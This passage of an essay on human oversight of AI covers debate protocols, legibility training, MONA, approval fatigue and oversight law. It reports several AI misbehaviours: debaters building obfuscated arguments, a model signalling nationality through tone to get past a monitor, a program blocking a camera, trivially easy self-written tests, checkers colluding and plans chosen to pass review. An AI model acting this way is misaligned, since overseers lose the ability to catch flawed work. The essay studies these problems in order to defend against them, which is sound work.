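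The assumption that an honest system can win is the most doubtful of the three. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020, using physics puzzles as questions and people as debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, they report finding remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know what happened next.

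They found no remedy for what they call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

Their example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without making progress on the factoring. If the debaters keep dividing the range, the judge will end up checking a small part of it that almost certainly contains no factor.

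Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would defeat a debate, because it looks so different from the honest one. But they built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then repeats the process. After ten such claims, a debater with a wrong answer can expect about five to be false, without knowing which.

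The honest debater can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge thinks it equally likely to be sound or to contain one mistake. If she checks ten steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability she assigns to the argument containing a mistake falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

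Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert's answer may be justified by concepts and intuitions she developed over years, while any argument for it that a layperson could follow would be far too long.

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols for this in which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the complete argument, in this form, may be too long even for an AI system to produce.

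*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the critic's task. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, rather than find a false one. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left. The prover gains the difference between the outcome and the estimate if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it did not.

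Suppose there are ten smaller claims, one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that 90% is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" also gains it nothing on average. A prover that knows all ten claims are true gains 0.1 every time it says "too low". The prover therefore scores better with an argument whose parts it knows to be true than with one it merely hopes nobody can refute.

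Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also secure a minimum reward, but only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the following holds whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

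For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the claim that most studies favour the drug is stable with ρ = 4. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem by changing the definition of stability.

The switching schedule is a bad fit because one overloaded line can ruin it. Dividing it into halves gives ρ = 2 and d = 16 levels, so the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/131,072. The estimator must be extremely accurate to distinguish this from a dishonest prover's reward, and the theorem's upper bound on its work grows with the square of 131,072, about 17 billion. The actual work might be less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be less than simulating all 40,000 steps.

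If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. For the engineer, rejecting a sound plan does less harm than accepting a flawed one.

The theorem also assumes that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim correctly, that people judge the final ones correctly, and that the estimator can draw on the prover's own abilities. It does not cover a prover that is much stronger than its critic. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it could still fail for tonight's schedule. The safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) therefore explicitly requires a setting that can tolerate some errors. That argument concerns an AI research assistant, and a damaged grid can tolerate fewer errors.

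### Experiments with human judges

Many early experiments kept information from the judge. Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge and hid most of each image of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but chose correctly 88.9% of the time when an honest system and a lying one took turns selecting the pixels. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave a text to the debaters but not to the judge. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between strong models helped weaker judges in this setting. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) hid nothing from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

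Hidden information makes the debaters' task easier, because one of them can end an argument by quoting the right sentence. The engineer already has the whole schedule, so nobody can help her by quoting from it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judge claims about it. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The systems had reference sources to cite, so the judges lacked access to evidence as well as expertise. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

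Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no private text. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. The main results of the three experiments are:

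| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, debate before a program | Most of the image | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Sources and expertise | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, lone adviser | Sources and expertise | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3% | 57.6% |
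| Carro and colleagues, lone adviser | Knowledge of the subject | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, votes weighted by confidence | Knowledge of the subject | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the final figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It represents 53 right answers from 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The people who debated also started ten points lower than those with a lone adviser, which left them more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which is not statistically significant for groups of this size.

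Combining judges looks more promising. Carro and colleagues got their best results by counting independent votes and giving confident judges more weight, while discussion among the judges after a debate added nothing. Confidence was informative, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it did not significantly help the other, weaker AI judges when they judged without an instruction to hold a particular belief. Replacing the engineer with a weaker model to save her time would therefore not be safe.

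Even this experiment mainly tested a gap in background knowledge. A participant who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed needed a fact that they could have understood immediately. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, where the obfuscated arguments appeared, come closer to the engineer's difficulty with the schedule because the judges could not follow the full reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability. Success became rarer in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

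### Training systems to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested judges who had all the information but too little time. They trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems and gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When they rewarded the model only for right answers, it got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the people checking them became slower and less accurate.

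The researchers then trained the model against a smaller one, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in half of its attempts and incorrect ones in the other half. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions written to be correct. These people had taken no part in the training, so the verifier had been a reasonable substitute for a hurried person.

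This worked when the verifier used a thousandth of the larger model's computation. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task, though they may also have chosen poor training settings. If they are right, the method will stop working when the gap between a system and its overseer is too large.

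Making solutions checkable also reduced accuracy in that experiment, from 80% to 60% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee propose training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in checkable form without changing the answer. In their own test with small models, 57.0% of the solver's answers were right, as were 56.9% of the rewritten solutions, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

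A translator of this kind might turn the 40,000 steps into a few hundred stages, each with a stated result that the engineer could compare with a simulation. But the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so her check must be able to expose a flawed schedule even when it is well explained.

### Explanations that would have failed for a bad plan

An explanation can convince people even when the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges who heard from a single adviser agreed more often when the adviser was stronger. The advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate as the advisers improved.

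A persuasive explanation can be weak evidence that an adviser is right. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with a single adviser ended up agreeing with it in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when it was right and in 144 of 230 (63%) when it was wrong. Agreement was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when the adviser was right.

The engineer can apply the same measure to an explanation of the schedule. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the schedule is sound, which is odds of four to one. She should accept it only at odds better than twelve to one, so the explanation must be more than three times as likely to convince her if the schedule is sound as if it is flawed. With the lone adviser's ratio of 1.3, she would be only 84% sure after being convinced, and accepting would be worth about 4.8, less than the 10 from her own plan. Debate in the same experiment led to the right answer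 70% of the time. If it erred equally often on true and false claims, its ratio would be about 2.3, which is still too low.

A machine check of line loads can have a much higher ratio for the flaws it covers, because a schedule that overloads a line in the model will fail the check. The drawn route through the maze works the same way. If the maze has no way out, every route drawn from the entrance to the exit must cross a wall, and a person following it with her finger will find where it does.

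## What human approval achieves in each case

After the checks and explanations, the engineer still has to accept or reject the plan, and she can accept it for two kinds of reason. In approval by judgment, her reasons come from the plan itself, so she would have rejected it if it had been flawed. In approval on trust, her reasons come from what she knows about its source, such as the system's record or its maker's reputation, so she would have accepted a flawed plan from the same system just as readily.

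Trust can be sensible if the system has a good enough record. But asking her to approve each schedule then adds nothing, because she could have decided in advance to accept them all.

Most approvals combine the two. Trust sets the odds she starts with, and judgment changes them by Bayes' rule:

odds after a plan passes review = odds before × (share of sound plans that pass ÷ share of flawed plans that pass)

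### How good a review has to be

The engineer still needs to be more than about 92% sure that a plan is sound before accepting it. Suppose the system's record makes her 80% sure, and her review passes 90% of sound plans and 50% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it passes 720 of the 800 sound ones and 100 of the 200 flawed ones. A plan that passes is sound with probability 720/820, about 88%, so she should still refuse it. If her review passes only 20% of flawed plans, the probability is 720/760, about 95%, and she should accept.

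| Sound plans passed | Flawed plans passed | All proposals passed | Chance that a passed plan is sound | Average value of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 88% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 30% | 78% | 92% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 76% | 95% | 11.6 |

If her review passes sound and flawed plans equally often, she stays at 80% no matter how many plans she rejects. To do better than her own plan, which is worth 10, she has to catch more than 70% of the flawed ones.

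An overseer may catch nearly every damaged line by telephoning about the neighbouring grid, but she will probably catch very little by reading 40,000 steps on a screen. Without a simulator, a checker or an experiment, she is relying on trust when she approves the schedule or the plan based on an unfamiliar effect.

These figures also assume that the system does not choose plans by whether they will pass her review. Suppose that whenever it has no sound plan, it produces ten flawed ones, predicts her verdicts and submits one she would pass. If each flawed plan has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the ten would pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Even if every sound plan passed, a pass would then raise her confidence that the plan is sound only from 80% to 82%.

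### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to refuse any plan and still leave the decision to whoever proposes the plans. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". It gives the example of top executives who often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

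In their model, a superior and a subordinate look into several possible projects. She learns what they are all worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he knows, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. She accepts it, because a project she picked blindly might be disastrous. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect:

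E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose an overseer understands the options 20% of the time and a system understands them 90% of the time. She makes the choice herself in 20% of cases, and in 8% neither of them knows enough to choose. In the other 72%, the system's choice is carried out, although she could have refused it every time. If α is 0.8, she gets about 78% of B, so the arrangement suits her quite well.

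The superior's best policy in this model is to rubber-stamp the subordinate's recommendation, because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. The engineer lacks that assurance because she loses 60 if a plan is flawed. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in a footnote, where one of the projects would harm the superior. She then approves a recommendation only after receiving information that rules that project out.

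That information has to be "hard", meaning the engineer can verify it immediately and without effort or expense. "Soft" information, which she cannot verify, amounts to a suggestion. A simulation she can repeat is close to hard information about line loads, while the system's assurance that its schedule is safe is soft. Her right to refuse is therefore useful even when she cannot understand the schedule, because she can use it to demand evidence she can check.

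The subordinate may not want to help her investigate. If she knows the projects' values, she chooses her own favourite, which gives him on average a fraction β of what he would get from his favourite. If she doesn't, he gets his favourite whenever he knows which it is, which happens with probability e. So he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. The better informed he is, the more closely their interests must agree before he will help. A system need not have a preference about whose plan the engineer uses, but one trained to get its plans adopted would have the same reason to leave her uninformed.

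Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates real authority. Company directors who wait for the annual report to get involved usually have to approve it. The engineer, with 40,000 steps and twenty minutes, is overloaded and short of time.

In the model, superiors also have a reason to leave subordinates alone. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This effect seems less important for a system that searches for as long as its operators run it.

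An organisation can also let a subordinate begin without approval and stop him later if continuing would do more harm than reversing course. This works well for decisions that are easy to reverse, but stopping the switching schedule at step 900 might leave the grid in a worse state than either plan would have.

### Whether people could check a plan powerful enough to matter

The engineer can always use her own plan, so refusing costs her at most 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that humanity will have no such alternative once artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he first published in 2022 for expecting disaster, includes an argument that people could not check the plans that mattered most:

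1. Several developers will eventually be able to build an AGI that would kill everyone. Somebody must therefore use an AGI for a "pivotal act", powerful enough to stop the others.
2. People cannot perform such an act by themselves now, so the plan must rely on things the AGI has worked out and they have not.
3. The AGI searches options that people don't, and its plan takes effect through a world that they only partly understand.
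4. People who lack the facts that make a plan work cannot use their own knowledge to work out all its results.
5. No plan is therefore both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by people who need the check to make it safe.

People can sometimes judge something they could not find themselves, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and they can learn a missing fact and test it. But a plan, unlike a proof, can have effects that nobody thought to write down. The argument therefore depends more on the third premise than on people's inability to find the plan.

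The fourth premise is also stronger than an overseer needs. The engineer does not foresee every result of borrowing power, but she only has to rule out those bad enough to change her decision. Yudkowsky would answer that the plan may come from a system trying to deceive her. He says nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan from an equally intelligent, hostile human who was trying to fool them, let alone a plan from an AGI.

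In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano rejects the first premise. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger without a single decisive act, for example by advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. He also calls the claim that people couldn't check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in his view checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research and development. However, experience in those fields comes mostly from checking work done by humans.

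When failures are visible and survivable, people can instead judge plans by their outcomes, as a customer judges a builder by the finished house. In the list MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but says that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but thinks that experiments beforehand can teach people a lot. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a December 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said that researchers can already test and improve ways of overseeing superhuman systems, though he sees some risk that success will not carry over to systems powerful enough to take control.

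An overseer could also judge the reasoning that led to a plan. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects comments from eight team members. One mostly agreed that people cannot evaluate a plan's consequences directly, but thought they might be able to do so by evaluating the reasoning. This works only if the system either shows the reasoning that actually produced the plan or gives an argument that justifies the plan by itself, as a proof would. Yudkowsky's claim that no plan is both powerful enough and checkable was among the claims that most divided the team.

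Other AI systems could help check the work, as Leike suggests in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate against people even if their goals differ. A system that designs a dangerous machine could promise half the universe to any checker that approves the design, provided the checker could verify the promise. The engineer can confirm any flaw that a checker reports, but if it reports none, she is still approving the design on trust, now in both systems.

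Finally, people could accept only the plans they can check. Yudkowsky says a system too weak to be dangerous is like a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a less careful developer from destroying the world six months later. If he is right about the first premise, people might lose everything by refusing an uncheckable plan. If Christiano is right, the loss is closer to the engineer's 5, repeated many times.

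### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Refusing unfamiliar plans does not help much if training has already taught the system to make bad plans look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose changing the training instead. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and never according to how things later turn out.

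Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, favours the action a in a situation s that maximises:

immediate reward for a + expected total of all later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward for a + overseer's estimate of how much a improves future prospects

Suppose a system can start plan A or plan B. Neither earns an immediate reward, but A will earn 15 later and B will earn 10. The engineer understands the value of B and gives its first step an approval score of 10, but she sees little merit in A and gives its first step 2. Ordinary training favours A, while MONA favours B. If A is as good as its rewards suggest, choosing B leaves her 5 worse off. If A would earn its rewards by disabling a meter and is really worth −50, choosing B leaves her 60 better off.

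Reward hacking means obtaining reward in a way the designer would not want. MONA is meant to prevent the multi-step kind, which requires at least two steps in combination. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote a program that had to pass them. It was rewarded for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured scores were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured scores were lower and the programs were better. Both methods used the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for the program no longer influenced how the model wrote the tests.

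In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it dwelt on how little money she had to spare. The monitor read the whole text and almost never penalised it. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

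The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for using nationality in its summaries. It still avoided mentioning nationality openly and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The last setting was a simple grid on which a program had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the program could score with both boxes if it blocked the camera first. The program was more likely to learn this trick the more steps ahead it was trained to look, and it did not learn it with MONA. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's foresight, the program needed to look further ahead to do well, but even with large errors they could find a number of steps at which it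 succeeded without cheating.

The benefit disappears if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers scored each rewritten loan application by the decision a fixed model then made from it, the hidden hints about nationality returned. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hints and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the application because she trusted the traders, without knowing why they expected it to do well.

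With MONA, a system could still learn to suggest borrowing power from the neighbouring grid, because the engineer would see the merit of the idea as soon as she heard it. But MONA would give the system little incentive to learn even very good plans if she could not see their merit. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with MONA would have found the move, and in 2025 they judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

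MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers without solving the problem. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. If the system submits its 40,000-entry schedule as a single step, MONA does not help the engineer judge it.

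### How people approve what AI agents propose

An overseer who could judge a step may not bother to. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are often designed to ask for permission along the way, and the person who answers is usually trying to finish her own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

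Experienced programmers also take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. In the MONA experiment, the second shortcut would have led them to accept bad programs, because the model had written the tests itself and made them easy.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on an agent also makes people worse at overseeing it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. An engineer who has let a system restore the grid nine times may find the tenth plan harder to judge than the first. If developers use careless approvals as training data, those approvals can also do lasting damage by teaching the agent that its flawed actions were acceptable.

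Some of this evidence consists of users' own accounts, but neither these nor a high approval rate can show how many harmful actions the users let through. If fatigue made the engineer pass 50% of flawed plans instead of 20%, her overall approval rate would rise only from 76% to 82%, yet she would do better to ignore her own review. To detect the change, her employer would have to add known flaws to some proposals and count how many she caught.

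An overseer can prevent some failures just by paying attention. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Any office manager could have refused to give away a games console, but to catch every bad sale she would have had to review every sale, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save her.

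Mitchell and colleagues recommend making users pause to think, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them practice to maintain their skills. These measures may help an engineer notice that a plan omits the pumping station, but they would not help her work out the combined effect of 40,000 steps.

### How far experts agree about a proposal

Attentive experts may also judge badly if nobody can yet say what a good proposal looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

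Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. After discussion, agreement across all judgments was 49%. Among judgments made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the rise could be due to chance.

With some assumptions, we can estimate how often researchers are right from how often they agree. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers make mistakes independently and equally often. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%.

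A reviewer who was right this often about both sound and flawed plans would pass sound ones 1.6 times as often as flawed ones in the first case and 4 times as often in the second. The engineer needs a ratio above 3, so only the confident judgments would be good enough for her. Even those may fall short, because experts who share a mistaken belief will agree without being right.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match that researcher's preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. So the engineer could not have handed this kind of judgment to an AI assistant.

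A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. That is correct, since they scored fifteen proposals in 90 minutes and discussed them for another 60. More time would probably have helped, but an overseer with many proposals to review may not have ten minutes for each.

Recordings of the discussions suggest which disagreements more information could have resolved. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague could have corrected either problem in a sentence. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which might take an experiment to settle. In 21%, researchers weighed or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently, and explaining the proposal again would not have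 settled the disagreement.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, override it, monitor the system for anomalies, and remain alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. The requirement for interpretable output supports approval by judgment, and the warning about reliance concerns misplaced trust. But the Article sets no minimum share of flawed outputs that overseers must catch, so an engineer could have all the abilities it lists and still approve half of the flawed schedules.

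For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer passed 90% of correct matches and 20% of false ones, and their mistakes were independent, 81% of correct matches and 4% of false ones would pass both reviews. But if both reviewers simply trusted the system, the second would catch no false matches that the first had missed.

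Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ran a vending machine, for example, probably would not be high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

American law on clinical software comes closer to separating judgment from trust. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted from its definition of a medical device some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Software that is not exempt can be regulated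 as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration may require evidence that it is safe and effective.

The software's maker therefore faces fewer legal requirements when the clinician can judge each recommendation for herself. If she would have to trust the software, a regulator may first examine whether it is trustworthy. The condition depends on what the software enables her to do and how its maker intends her to use it, so it does not ensure that she reviews any recommendation while a patient is waiting.

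A doctor can easily review a warning that two drugs interact if it cites the evidence, even if she had forgotten the interaction. A risk score that combines 5,000 measurements is much harder for her to review, and printing all 5,000 would not help.
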